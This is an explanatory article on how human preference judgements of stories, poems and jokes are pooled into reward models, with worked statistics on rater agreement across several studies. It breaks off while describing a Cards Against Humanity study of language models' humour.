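# Disagreement between raters of creative writing, and what reward models learn from it

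## How are readers' preferences collected, measured and turned into a reward?

A language model first learns to write by predicting the next word in a very large body of text. Its developers then train it further so that its answers suit its readers. They can use programs to check sums and code, but not to confirm that a story is good. For stories, poems and jokes, they therefore ask people which of two texts is better, collect many thousands of these judgments, and train the model to produce more of what people chose. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

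Raters often disagree, and even two attentive readers can prefer different stories from the same pair. Most developers combine their answers without recording who gave which. To judge how this affects a model's writing, one has to know how the training works and how to read agreement statistics. Agreement within the same group can be 0.2 or 0.9, depending on whether one compares individuals or averages.

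### From two stories to a preference label

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic form of the procedure, which was used to train InstructGPT, an OpenAI system that preceded ChatGPT. One of the paper's sample requests asks for a short story in which a bear visits the beach, befriends a seal and goes home. Suppose the model writes two versions, A and B. A rater, meaning a person who scores a text or chooses between two, reads both on one screen and clicks on the one they prefer. The stored result, "A over B for this request", is a preference label.

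Raters usually compare two texts, but the way they record their preference varies. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) had expert screenwriters read a narrative context and two candidate stories, choose one and write down their reasons, which produced a test set of 500 pairs. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) also had people compare 500 pairs of stories, and shuffled the order within each pair so that a habit of favouring the first text would not bias the result. In other interfaces, raters also indicate how much better the chosen text is. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes five-point scales with a tie in the middle and eight-point scales with no tie option. Developers often discard this detail and train only on which text was preferred, so a slight preference counts the same as a strong one.

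Ouyang and colleagues saved time by having raters rank between four and nine answers at once. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, but all 36 labels come from one person judging answers to one request. The labels were so strongly correlated that the reward model overfitted when the team shuffled them into the data as separate items. The team then processed each ranking as a single unit.

One reason to ask raters to compare stories, rather than give each a mark out of five, is that raters use marking scales differently. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) analyses a set of expert aesthetic judgements in which one rater's average mark was 2.30 and another's was 3.65. The share of marks at the very ends of the scale ranged from 10% to 81% across raters. When the experts compared pairs instead, their individual rankings were closer to the group's, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.92,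 compared with 0.71 to 0.87 for marks. However, a comparison does not record whether both texts were poor.

Preference labels can be collected without hired raters. *StoryAlign* (2026) describes about 100,000 story pairs gathered automatically. Roughly 6,000 of them pair human-written stories and use reader engagement to determine which is preferred. For others, the team hypothesized that a model would write the better story if it had a human-written continuation to guide it, and checked this on 20 pairs. Developers also use language models as judges. Lambert writes that nobody outside the companies knows the balance of human and machine labels behind the latest models, though the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

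Only a few people judge each pair of texts. Jha (2026) points out in *Whose Gold?* that PRISM, a public collection of conversations with language models, assigns one participant to each conversation, so no two people rate the same item. MultiPref, also public, has four labels per pair. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked three to five people to rate each pair of answers, then averaged the three labels that agreed most closely. If even those three differed widely, the team dropped the pair, reasoning that the task was "overly subjective" or that raters had missed something. Dropping such pairs makes sense for questions of fact, but with stories it removes the pairs on which tastes differ most.

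The rater's identity is usually lost too. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, note that developers combine raters' data anonymously, so the program that learns from it receives the texts and the winner but not the rater's identity. According to Jha, few public collections keep each rater's labels. The loss is hard to repair later. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous one-off choices are not enough to distinguish lasting disagreement from momentary wavering, whereas repeated labels from the same rater are. Preference labels merged from many raters without regard to who gave them are called pooled labels.

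### From pooled labels to a score

A reward model is a program that learns from preference labels to score any text. Developers usually build one from a language model by replacing the last layer, which predicts the next word, with a small layer that outputs a single number. Given the request and one story, the reward model returns r, the story's score.

The labels contain winners and no scores, so training needs a rule that connects the two. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and assumes that the chance of preferring one text to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

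P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give each story a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring story a 73% chance, and a lead of two points gives it 88%. Adding ten points to every score doesn't change these chances, because the formula uses only the difference between scores. The same model is used for ranking as well as training. *HumorRank* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026) fits it to thousands of contests between jokes, judged by language models, to rank nine systems by how well they write humour.

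Training adjusts the reward model until the labels it has seen become as probable as possible. In practice this means making the following quantity small, on average over all labels:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is close to zero when the chosen text already has a much higher score, and it grows when the reward model scores the rejected text higher. Suppose 100 raters judge the two bear stories and 65 choose A. Write g for A's lead in score. During training, each of the 65 labels pushes g up in proportion to 1 − σ(g), and each of the other 35 pushes it down in proportion to σ(g). These effects balance when σ(g) = 0.65, which puts A about 0.62 points ahead. If the developer first takes a majority vote, the 35 dissenting labels are discarded, and nothing in the remaining data for this pair limits A's lead. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes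 majority voting as standard practice where a pair has several labels.

No real pair gets 100 labels. A single label for A doesn't show whether 65 or 95 readers in 100 would have chosen it, so the reward model has to estimate the split from similar texts in its training data. It also has to treat all raters as the same judge. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the assumption that raters are interchangeable and that their conflicting choices are noisy readings of one common truth. If raters' tastes differ, the fitted score is a compromise between them, and the mathematics of the fit determines what kind. Disagreement also limits how accurately the score can predict raters' choices. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices of raters whose labels were in the training data and 69.6% of the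 choices of other raters.

### From the score to the writer model

In the last step, developers use the reward model to train the writer model, the language model whose writing they want to improve. The writer model receives a request and writes a story, which the reward model scores. An optimisation algorithm then changes the writer model slightly so that high-scoring stories become more likely. This cycle repeats over many thousands of requests. No human reads these stories, so the raters influence this step only through the reward model's scores.

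A writer model that chased the score without restraint could drift into odd text that happens to score well. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the model as it stood before this stage. Leaving aside a further term that preserves general language ability, their training maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

where x is the request, y the story, π the probability that the writer model now gives to the story, and π₀ the probability it gave before. A large β keeps the model close to its starting point and a small β lets the score dominate.

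Halpern and colleagues give the formula for the best possible solution to this problem, in which the trained model's probability for a story is proportional to π₀ · e^(r/β). A small difference in score can therefore become a large difference in how often the model writes each story. The two bear stories, for example, are 0.62 points apart. If the original model was equally likely to write either, and β is 0.1 (a value chosen here for illustration), the ideal trained model writes A about 490 times as often as B, although 35 readers in 100 preferred B. Actual training stops short of this ideal but moves the model towards it.

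Developers can repeat the procedure, collecting new comparisons of the improved model's stories and fitting a new reward model to those comparisons. Some skip the separate reward model and train the writer model directly on the preference labels, using a loss derived from the same Bradley–Terry assumption.

### How to measure agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of pairs on which two raters chose the same text. Ouyang and colleagues report 72.6% for the raters who supplied their training data. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project on summaries, shows how much the figure depends on the material. Its researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest. They agreed on 95% of the comparisons they had discussed with each other, but that figure reflects persuasion as well as judgement.

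An agreement rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often raters would agree by guessing. Two people who guess will agree half the time when choosing between two texts, and 25% of the time when choosing among four. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers chose among four texts and agreed on only about 60% of items. The summary researchers agreed on 73% of a subset of ordinary pairs. As a share of the maximum possible improvement over guessing, the two results are almost the same, at 0.47 and 0.46.

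Chance-corrected agreement makes this adjustment as a matter of course. For two raters the standard form is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. Suppose two raters each pick story A half the time and agree on 65 of every 100 pairs. By chance, both would pick A on a quarter of the pairs and B on another quarter, so chance agreement is 0.50. Kappa is then (0.65 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.30. This is the same as if the raters agreed on 30 pairs and chose at random on the other 70, matching on half of them.

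Chance agreement depends on how often each rater picks each answer. If both raters picked A on 80% of pairs, they would agree on 68% by chance, and the same 65 matches would give a kappa slightly below zero. This matters whenever one side is clearly stronger, as when a new model is compared with an old one.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more raters. For each item, it uses the share of rater pairs that agree, so a two-to-one split among three raters counts as one third. The average over all items is the observed agreement, and the agreement expected by chance is calculated from how often raters gave each answer overall. *Rubric Curriculum RL* had three raters judge pairs of stories. Any two raters agreed on between 76.8% and 84.8% of the story pairs, yet Fleiss' kappa was 0.548. If there were no ties, those figures are consistent with raters choosing one system's stories between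 two thirds and three quarters of the time.

Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It can be used when each rater has seen only some of the items, and it lets the analyst count a difference between 4 and 5 on a scale as smaller than one between 1 and 5. Weighted versions of Cohen's kappa also penalise large differences more than small ones. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) recommends Cohen's kappa for two raters, Fleiss' kappa when all raters see all items, and alpha when they do not, and advises against reporting percentages alone.

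These corrections don't help if the analyst has already removed the disagreement. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89 for their data and credit it partly to the filtering described above. The previous dataset in the series, HelpSteer2-Preference, reached 0.878 after similar filtering. Zhang and colleagues used the individual judgements behind HelpSteer2, including the high-disagreement items left out of the public release, and obtained 0.389. For MultiPref they found 0.268. The two HelpSteer2 figures are not directly comparable, because Zhang and colleagues inferred preferences from the marks that raters gave each answer separately. Even so, the gap is large enough to justify checking, for any published kappa, whether labels were removed before it was calculated.

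### One rater and the average of many

When raters give marks, analysts often measure their agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in marks that comes from differences between the texts. It is near 1 when some stories earn high marks from everybody and others earn low marks from everybody, and near 0 when the marks depend mostly on who happened to be reading.

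The intraclass correlation comes in two versions that answer different questions, and confusing them is probably the easiest mistake to make with this literature. One version gives single-rater reliability, which is how well one rater's scores predict another's. The other gives the reliability of an average over k raters, which is how well the average mark from one panel predicts the average from a second panel of the same size. The Spearman–Brown formula connects them. If r is now the single-rater reliability (and no longer a reward), then

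reliability of the average of k raters = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The formula follows from what averaging does. Let T be the variance that comes from the texts and E the variance from everything else, so that r = T / (T + E). Averaging over k independent raters leaves T alone and shrinks E to E/k. The reliability of the average is therefore T / (T + E/k), which rearranges to the expression above. Even weak agreement between individuals builds up quickly:

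| Single-rater reliability | Average of 3 raters | Average of 10 raters | Average of 48 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.97 |

In the middle row, a panel of 48 has a reliability of 0.92 although any two of its members agree only weakly. This is possible because averaging keeps what raters have in common and cancels the rest, including both lapses of attention and settled tastes such as a dislike of sentimental endings. A reliability of 0.92 means that a second panel of 48 people from the same population would put the stories in nearly the same order, but a single new reader might not. Under the same assumptions, the panel's average accounts for about 18% of the variation in one new reader's marks. Even a panel split into two camps with opposed tastes could produce a steady average, provided that the same camp was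 always larger.

Running the formula backwards shows how much individual readers differ. *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026) cites a 2022 project in which three raters judged stories on six criteria, with an average reliability of 0.40 for the three together. For a single rater, that corresponds to a reliability of about 0.18, ranging from 0.11 for surprise to 0.30 for complexity. A reward model trained on one label per pair learns from single-rater judgements.

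## How much do readers disagree about stories and poems?

Researchers seldom publish how well one reader's judgement of a story or poem predicts another's, although that is the figure that matters for training. Some report the reliability of a panel's average mark, some report a kappa for choices between two texts, and others report a percentage. We can compare these results by asking how often two readers from the same group would agree if each had to pick the better of two texts. If they guessed, they would agree 50% of the time.

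Where raters chose between texts, the answer is simply the observed agreement. Where they gave marks, the single-rater reliability r allows an estimate. If the two readers' marks follow bell curves with a correlation of r, the chance that they put two randomly chosen texts in the same order is

1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

with the arcsine in radians. A reliability of 0.2 gives 56%, 0.4 gives 63% and 0.8 gives 80%. The formula ignores tied marks, which are common on short scales, so its results are approximate. Even so, they show how little a modest correlation is worth when a reader has to choose.

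### Marks for stories

The average reliability of 0.40 mentioned earlier comes from HANNA, a collection of scored stories that Chhun, Colombo and colleagues published in 2022. Three raters scored the stories on six criteria, and *Retell, Reward, Repeat* lists the reliability of the three-rater average for each criterion. The single-rater figures come from applying the Spearman–Brown formula in reverse, and the last column comes from the arcsine formula.

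| Criterion | Average of 3 raters | Single rater | Two readers order two stories the same way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | 0.56 | 0.30 | 60% |
| Relevance | 0.48 | 0.24 | 58% |
| Engagement | 0.46 | 0.22 | 57% |
| Empathy | 0.34 | 0.15 | 55% |
| Coherence | 0.29 | 0.12 | 54% |
| Surprise | 0.28 | 0.11 | 54% |

Raters agree on coherence almost as little as they do on surprise, although coherence seems much less like a matter of taste. Some of the disagreement may come from how raters used the scale. The version of the intraclass correlation used here counts differences in harshness as disagreement, so a rater who scores every story one point lower than a colleague lowers the result, even if the two rank the stories identically. Raters might therefore agree somewhat more often than the last column indicates if they chose directly between the same stories.

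*Retell, Reward, Repeat* tried to keep taste out of the ratings by asking about structure. It used 200 retellings, each a few sentences long, of 50 very short stories with one event changed. For each story, a person wrote one retelling and three language models wrote one each. Without knowing who or what had written each text, three raters tagged the stages of its plot using literary theorist Tzvetan Todorov's five-stage scheme. They then judged whether the text was logical, whether its events were connected, and whether it was as complete as the original.

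The raters agreed more than HANNA's did on most of these questions. The reliability of the three-rater average was 0.67 for connectedness, 0.64 for the number of plot stages and 0.58 for completeness, or 0.40, 0.37 and 0.32 for a single rater. For logic it was only 0.36, or 0.16 for a single rater. One of the retellings shows how raters can disagree about logic. Evan goes to a shop to buy a bicycle, forgets his money, and looks around for something else he can afford. Two raters gave the story full marks for logic. One of them assumed that Evan had left the bicycle money at home but still had his everyday cash. The third gave it the lowest mark because a man without money can't afford anything. The text supports both readings, so reading it more closely would not settle the disagreement.

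Some of the improvement over HANNA may come from the choice of stories rather than the questions. The team had kept the 50 stories from a larger pool for which the three models' versions differed most. A more varied set of texts raises single-rater reliability even if the raters differ as much as before. Doubling the variance between texts alone would raise HANNA's average single-rater figure from 0.18 to 0.31.

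Vague vocabulary may also lower agreement, but it is probably not the main cause. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) studied about 1,200 concepts, such as "comic voice" and the coherence of a story's invented world, from eight domains where judgement is qualitative. They tested whether one language model could convey each concept to another, and found some that even much more capable models seemed likely to be unable to convey. People still agreed moderately or strongly on 76% of those concepts. Readers can evidently recognise the same quality in a text even when it is hard to put into words. To agree on which text is better, they must also give such qualities similar weight.

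### Choosing between two stories

Comparisons remove the problem of harsh and lenient markers, but agreement can still be low. In *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, Gurung and Lapata (2025) had two systems write the next chapter of recently published novels. Both used the same 7-billion-parameter language model, but only one wrote a plan first. Three raters judged each of 20 pairs of chapters, and all the raters had jobs in creative writing. Each comparison took about half an hour because raters first had to read a plot summary, notes on the characters and the previous chapter. They also had to justify their answers, and the researchers screened out people who rushed or wrote very little.

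Fleiss' kappa for overall preference was 0.21. It was 0.22 for creativity, 0.19 for the development of characters and settings, 0.18 for plot, 0.10 for the believability of characters and 0.06 for language. If the two systems had been equally popular and nobody had declared a tie, a kappa of 0.21 would mean that two raters agreed on about 60% of pairs. With only 20 pairs, chance can easily move a kappa by 0.1, so the order of the criteria means little. Kappa may have been low for language because raters often saw no difference between the two systems on that criterion. In the main comparison of these systems, which used one judgement per pair, the published win rates imply that raters saw no difference in language in 8 of 20 cases, against 2 of 20 for overall preference.

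Gurung and Lapata chose these two systems for the agreement test because they expected the systems' chapters to differ least. In early trials with less similar chapters, raters almost always preferred the 7-billion-parameter model's chapters to those of a 3-billion-parameter model, and they always preferred the novelist's real chapter to a model's. The researchers stopped collecting such pairs because the answers were predictable. Agreement within this one project therefore ranged from about 60% to nearly 100%, depending on which texts the raters compared.

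The same thing probably explains the much higher agreement in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, where any two of the three raters agreed on 77% to 85% of 500 story pairs. Each pair had one story from a model before the training and one from the same model after it. The raters were native English speakers with professional creative writing experience, and they chose the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

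The rate of unanimity can be used to estimate how readers in general would divide. If a share m of readers prefers one story of a pair, three readers chosen at random all agree with probability m³ + (1 − m)³. Setting this equal to 0.708 gives an m of about 0.89, so the stories in this study produced as much unanimity as if every pair had split readers 89 to 11. For two readers the probability is m² + (1 − m)², and the 60% agreement on chapters corresponds to a split of about 73 to 27. Real pairs vary around these values, and some are close to even while others are completely one-sided.

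The raters agreed more often than the trained model's overall popularity would explain. If three raters each favoured it 70.5% of the time, independently of one another, they would be unanimous on only 38% of pairs. The published figures also imply that all three preferred the untrained model's story on between 10% and 20% of pairs. The raters were often responding to the same things in individual stories. Length was not one of them, since a check found no systematic preference for longer or shorter stories.

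Some of the untrained model's faults are obvious. In one sample story, a former hacker on a first date compares banned playing cards to a security patch, his date laughs, and he feels relieved. A few paragraphs later, the whole passage repeats in nearly the same words. Readers can fault this repetition whatever their taste in fiction. Such flaws are the most likely reason for the high agreement, although the human comparison involved only one pair of systems and so could not test whether agreement depends on the size of the gap in quality. The texts also differed from Gurung and Lapata's in that they were complete short stories of around 1,000 words rather than chapters from the middle of a novel.

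### How a gap in quality changes agreement

Summaries offer a more direct comparison, because the same raters judged easy and hard pairs. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) reexamined the OpenAI summary data mentioned earlier. Agreement ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons, where both summaries came from the same trained model, to about 80% on the easiest, where one came from a weaker model and the other from a person.

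The effect is clearer in individual pairs. In one pair, both summaries of a post about a road trip across the United States included the question of whether the writer should revisit childhood places or see new ones, and the 22 raters split 11 to 11. Another pair was about a woman dating a married man. One summary described her situation clearly, while the other ended with a garbled sentence about what her friends see when they look at her. All 22 raters chose the clear one.

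Gooding and Mansoor tested how agreement between raters affects what a reward model learns. They trained four models on 2,000 comparisons each: one on the pairs with the highest agreement, one on those with the lowest, one on a spread of agreement levels and one on a random selection. The model trained on the spread predicted new choices best, ahead of the one trained on the highest-agreement pairs, even though the labels on those pairs are more dependable. The model trained on the lowest-agreement pairs learned slowest.

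The selection of training pairs also affected which qualities the reward models' scores tracked. The researchers compared each model's scores with expert marks for a separate set of news summaries. For the model trained on high-agreement pairs, the rank correlation was 0.75 for factual consistency but only 0.35 for coherence. For the model trained on the spread, it was 0.35 for consistency and 0.54 for coherence. The model trained on randomly selected pairs did fairly well on both, at 0.69 and 0.47. Each result comes from a single trained model and concerns summaries, so the exact numbers may not carry over to fiction. The pattern fits the researchers' argument that pairs with an obvious winner mostly teach a model to detect obvious faults.

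This matters for creative writing because developers often ask raters to compare two outputs of the same model, as in the hardest of the summary comparisons. Both stories then tend to share the model's strengths and weaknesses, and few pairs have a clear loser. Extra raters help only a little. In the summary data, raters agreed about 72% of the time overall, and taking the majority view of three people raised agreement to 77%.

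### Poems

The poetry study with the most readers also found the least agreement on quality. In *Individual Ratings of Vividness Predict Aesthetic Appeal in Poetry*, Belfi, Vessel and Starr (2017) asked people recruited online to read either haiku or sonnets. The study had more than 400 participants and used 111 haiku and 16 sonnets, according to *Research offers insight into poetry's aesthetic appeal* (2017), a release from Belfi's university, Missouri S&T. After each poem, readers rated how enjoyable or aesthetically appealing they found it, how vivid its imagery was, how relaxing or stimulating it was, and how positive or negative its content was.

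Readers generally agreed on whether a poem's content was positive or negative, but disagreed strongly about which poems were appealing. Carelessness can't be the whole explanation, because the same people rated the same poems on both questions, and if they had clicked at random they would have disagreed about the emotional tone too.

Pacific Standard's *What Makes a Poem Really Pop?* reports that vividness, meaning how clear a mental image a poem gave the reader, was the best predictor of appeal, but that readers disagreed strongly about which poems were vivid. Two people can therefore enjoy poems for the same reason and still prefer different ones. A reward model receives the poem's words but not the image in a particular reader's mind, so pooled labels can at best teach it which poems most people find vivid.

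The choice of poems probably lowered agreement too. The haiku came from published volumes of Bashō, Buson, Issa and Richard Wright, and the sonnets were by poets including Henry Wadsworth Longfellow and Claude McKay. Editors had already judged these poems worth printing, so there were few plainly bad ones for readers to agree about.

In the 1920s the critic I. A. Richards gave about 100 literature students 13 poems, chosen to differ in quality, and had them write down their impressions without knowing the authors. He concluded that each reader had reached a different verdict. *On Elementary Affective Decisions*, a review of research on liking, describes a later project that reanalysed those responses statistically and ran two new studies with the same poems. The project found significant agreement on 37 of 40 scales, and very high agreement on liking.

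These conclusions can be reconciled. Statistical significance shows that readers agree more than they would by chance, and with 100 readers even a slight shared tendency is enough to show it. If single-rater reliability is 0.05, two readers would order a pair of poems the same way 52% of the time, but the average of 100 readers' ratings would have a reliability of 0.84. Richards was reading individual responses, where such a slight tendency would be invisible.

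Research on creativity has also relied on averages. Its standard method, the consensual assessment technique, has experts mark a set of works independently, each using their own idea of what is creative. Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008) had 10 experts and 106 nonexperts mark the creativity of 205 poems, and found the two groups' marks quite different (*A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*). Researchers in this field usually report Cronbach's alpha, which measures the reliability of a panel's average and is a different statistic from Krippendorff's alpha.

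Cronbach's alpha for expert panels is usually above 0.70 and often above 0.90, and psychologists have described this agreement as strikingly high. For a panel of ten, however, an alpha of 0.70 corresponds to a single-rater reliability of only 0.19, and an alpha of 0.90 to 0.47. Two experts with reliabilities in this range would rank a pair of poems the same way between 56% and 66% of the time.

Expert panels and online readers may therefore differ less than the published descriptions suggest. The experts were also asked about creativity and the online readers about appeal, and a reader can recognise a poem as creative without enjoying it. Developers who ask raters which poem they prefer are asking something closer to the question about appeal, on which the online readers agreed so little.

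### The figures side by side

The table below converts these results to the common scale. Percentages for marks come from the arcsine formula, and the first figure for chapters assumes an even contest without ties. In most rows, two readers agree on 54% to 66% of choices, but they agree on roughly 80% or more where one text had a clear advantage. Most of the story figures come from only three raters per text, so differences of a few points between rows mean little.

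| Source | Texts | Question | Published result | Two readers pick the same text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANNA, in *Retell, Reward, Repeat* | Stories | Six separate qualities | 0.28 to 0.56 for the average of 3 raters | 54% to 60% |
| *Retell, Reward, Repeat* | 200 short retellings | Logic and structure | 0.36 to 0.67 for the average of 3 raters | 55% to 63% |
| Gurung and Lapata | 20 pairs of chapters from similar systems | Overall preference | Kappa 0.21 | About 60% |
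| Gurung and Lapata | Chapters from a larger and a smaller model | Preference | Larger model almost always preferred | Close to 100% |
| *Rubric Curriculum RL* | 500 pairs of stories, before and after training | Overall preference | Kappa 0.548 | 77% to 85% |
| Gooding and Mansoor | Summaries from the same model | Preference | 65% agreement | 65% |
| Gooding and Mansoor | Summaries from a weaker model and a person | Preference | 80% agreement | 80% |
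| Belfi and colleagues | 111 haiku and 16 sonnets | Appeal | High disagreement | – |
| Typical expert panel of ten | Creative works | Creativity | Cronbach's alpha 0.70 to 0.90 | 56% to 66% |

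## How much do people disagree about which joke is funnier?

A joke takes seconds to read, so researchers can collect far more ratings of jokes than of stories. For *A Crowd-Annotated Spanish Corpus for Humor Analysis*, Castro, Chiruzzo and colleagues (2018) put about 27,000 Spanish tweets on a website and shared the link on social networks. Visitors said whether each tweet was meant to be humorous and, if so, chose one of five emoji to show how funny they found it. Nearly 1,300 people took part, and each tweet received about four answers.

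The visitors agreed fairly well on whether a tweet was meant as humour (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.57), but much less on how funny it was (0.16). Careless visitors account for little of this disagreement. Every session began with three tweets that had an obvious answer, and removing the people who failed this check raised alpha for funniness only from 0.14 to 0.16. The wording of the question matters more. Alpha for whether a tweet was humorous was 0.37 in an earlier project, whose interface blurred the difference between "not a joke" and "not funny".

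### Recognising a joke and enjoying it

The same gap appears in English with many more raters per joke. *SemEval-2021 Task 7* (Meaney, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) describes HaHackathon, a competition in which teams built programs to judge humour. Its dataset contains 8,000 tweets, plus 2,000 jokes from an online collection. Twenty people rated each text, five from each of four age groups between 18 and 70. All were native English speakers and US citizens, and most of the texts came from US accounts, which reduced the chance that raters would miss a cultural reference.

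The table shows alpha for both questions. For marks, alpha is close to single-rater reliability, so the arcsine formula from the previous section gives a rough estimate of how often two raters would rank two jokes in the same order.

| Raters | Is it meant as humour? | How funny is it? | Two raters order two jokes the same way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castro and colleagues, all raters | 0.57 | 0.16 | 55% |
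| Castro and colleagues, 11 busiest raters | 0.63 | 0.26 | 58% |
| HaHackathon | 0.74 | 0.12 | 54% |

Some of HaHackathon's high agreement on the first question comes from filtering. The organisers replaced any rater who recognised fewer than 60% of the ready-made jokes as humour, which affected 301 of 2,364 rating sessions. They had no comparable filter for funniness because there was no right answer to check ratings against.

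The mark a joke received depended more on who was reading it than on which joke it was. On a typical joke, individual marks had a standard deviation of about 1.3 points on a scale from 0 to 5. *UPB at SemEval-2021 Task 7* (Smădu, Cercel and Dascalu, 2021) reports that the jokes' average marks varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.56.

Average ratings still reflect something that raters share. By the Spearman–Brown formula, an alpha of 0.12 for single raters gives the average of 20 raters a reliability of about 0.74. *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (Sakabe, Kim and colleagues, 2025) shows that one crowd's average preferences can hold for another crowd. The study used Oogiri, a Japanese comedy game in which people give funny answers to a prompt. Four new raters scored answers to each of 200 prompts from 0 to 4. The answers that had received the most votes on a comedy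 website averaged 2.56, those with an average number of votes 1.91, and those with the fewest 1.23. Deliberately serious answers from a language model averaged 0.98. Raters can easily detect wide gaps in quality like these, as they can with stories.

### Can a program predict which jokes divide people?

If a program could predict from a joke's text that readers would disagree about it, developers could treat that joke's labels with more caution. In HaHackathon, 36 teams tried to make this prediction. Meaney and colleagues called a joke controversial if the variance of its marks was above the median for the training data. The organisers ranked the entries by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a program finds more of the controversial jokes and wrongly flags fewer others.

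| Program | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Winning entry | 0.630 | 49.4% |
| Always answers "controversial" | 0.624 | 45.4% |
| Always answers "not controversial" | 0 | 54.6% |

The winner barely beat a program that always gives the same answer, and it was less accurate than a program that always gives the opposite answer. Five teams' scores exactly matched those of a program that always answers "controversial". Smădu and colleagues noticed that their network gave the same answer for every text and concluded that it had learned nothing about this task.

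Even knowing each joke's exact average mark would not have helped much. The organisers calculated that a program could reach 58% accuracy by labelling every joke with an average above 2 as controversial.

Noise in the labels may partly explain this result. With 20 ratings per joke, chance can move the measured variance by roughly 0.5 in either direction, and the cut-off was 1.79. Many jokes near the cut-off would probably change category with a new panel, and no program can predict those changes. The leading teams also used language models released between 2018 and 2020, which were far weaker than current ones. The result therefore shows that 20 raters per joke were not enough to make controversy easy to learn, but it doesn't show that controversy is unpredictable. Reward models usually have to learn from far fewer labels per text.

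### Choosing between two machine-written jokes

Developers who train models to write jokes usually need comparisons between jokes, and recent projects have found little agreement in these either. *HumorGen* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026) trained a small language model to write jokes about news headlines and other prompts. Three people each judged the same 60 pairs of jokes without knowing which models had written them. All three chose the same joke in 19 pairs (31.7%).

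If three raters guessed which of two jokes was funnier, they would all agree on 25% of pairs on average, or 15 of 60. They would all agree on 19 or more pairs about 15% of the time, so the observed 19 (31.7%) is compatible with no real agreement. If there were no ties, two raters agreed on about 54% of pairs on average. The instructions mention only voting for the funnier joke, but if raters could also declare a tie, they would be unanimous by chance less often. With three equally popular options, the rate would be 11%, and 31.7% would then be clear evidence of some shared taste.

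Agreement was this low even though the researchers had selected the raters partly for agreeing with one another. After a qualification task, they chose the three from 12 candidates, all master's students in computer science or AI. A more varied group might agree even less.

The same paper reports an alpha of 0.412 for the three human raters and a language model as a fourth judge, and describes this as moderate agreement. That is hard to reconcile with the votes. If there were no ties, the human votes alone imply an alpha of about 0.09. Adding the language model should not have raised alpha, because it matched individual human votes only 52.4% of the time.

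The likely explanation is that Ajayi and Mitra recorded each vote as the name of the winning model in the human check for HumorRank, their ranking of joke-writing systems. Alpha estimates chance agreement from how often each label appears across all pairs. If nine models win equally often, two votes drawn at random name the same model only 11% of the time. But two raters looking at the same pair can name only two models, so they agree half the time by guessing. Raters who guessed on every pair would therefore reach an alpha of about 0.44.

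The three human raters in that check judged 90 pairs and reached an alpha of 0.416. That would mean they agreed on about 70% of the pairs if the votes were coded as "first joke" or "second joke", but perhaps only about half if they were coded by model name. The paper does not give the raw percentage, and ties were allowed, which complicates both estimates.

The two language models that judged the HumorRank tournament agreed on 82.9% of 25,200 comparisons. This figure is not directly comparable with the result from human raters, because the tournament included many one-sided contests, whereas the researchers chose the 90 pairs for human raters so that both jokes were funny. Still, a ranking judged by language models can look very stable without being much evidence that people would agree with it.

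Rankings based on human votes can also be stable, but the leads are small. In the competition described in *SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026), 37 teams submitted joke-writing systems, and people chose between two jokes at a time. The organisers converted the votes to Elo ratings, a scale from chess on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. The best English system was rated 1041 (95% confidence interval 1009 to 1064), as its developers report in *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026).

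If the average rating was 1000, as is usual, people would prefer the winning system's joke to an average competitor's about 56% of the time. Either the systems were about equally funny or people disagreed about which jokes were better, and we can't tell which from the ratings. The developers argue that results in this field depend strongly on who the raters are.

### Ten punchlines and one player

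Cards Against Humanity is a party game in which players complete a sentence on a black card with a punchline from a white card, often an offensive one. In the online version, each player sees one black card and picks the funniest of ten white cards. *Cards Against LLMs* (Fettach, Bied and colleagues, 2026) used records of these games to test whether language models share people's sense of humour.

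The study excluded rounds that took less than 10 seconds or more than two minutes, then drew 4,947 of the rest at random. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and xAI's Grok 4 each played every sampled round twice, with the white cards in a different order each time. The human players took part for fun, not as paid raters, so their choices are probably closer to ordinary amusement than most preference labels are.

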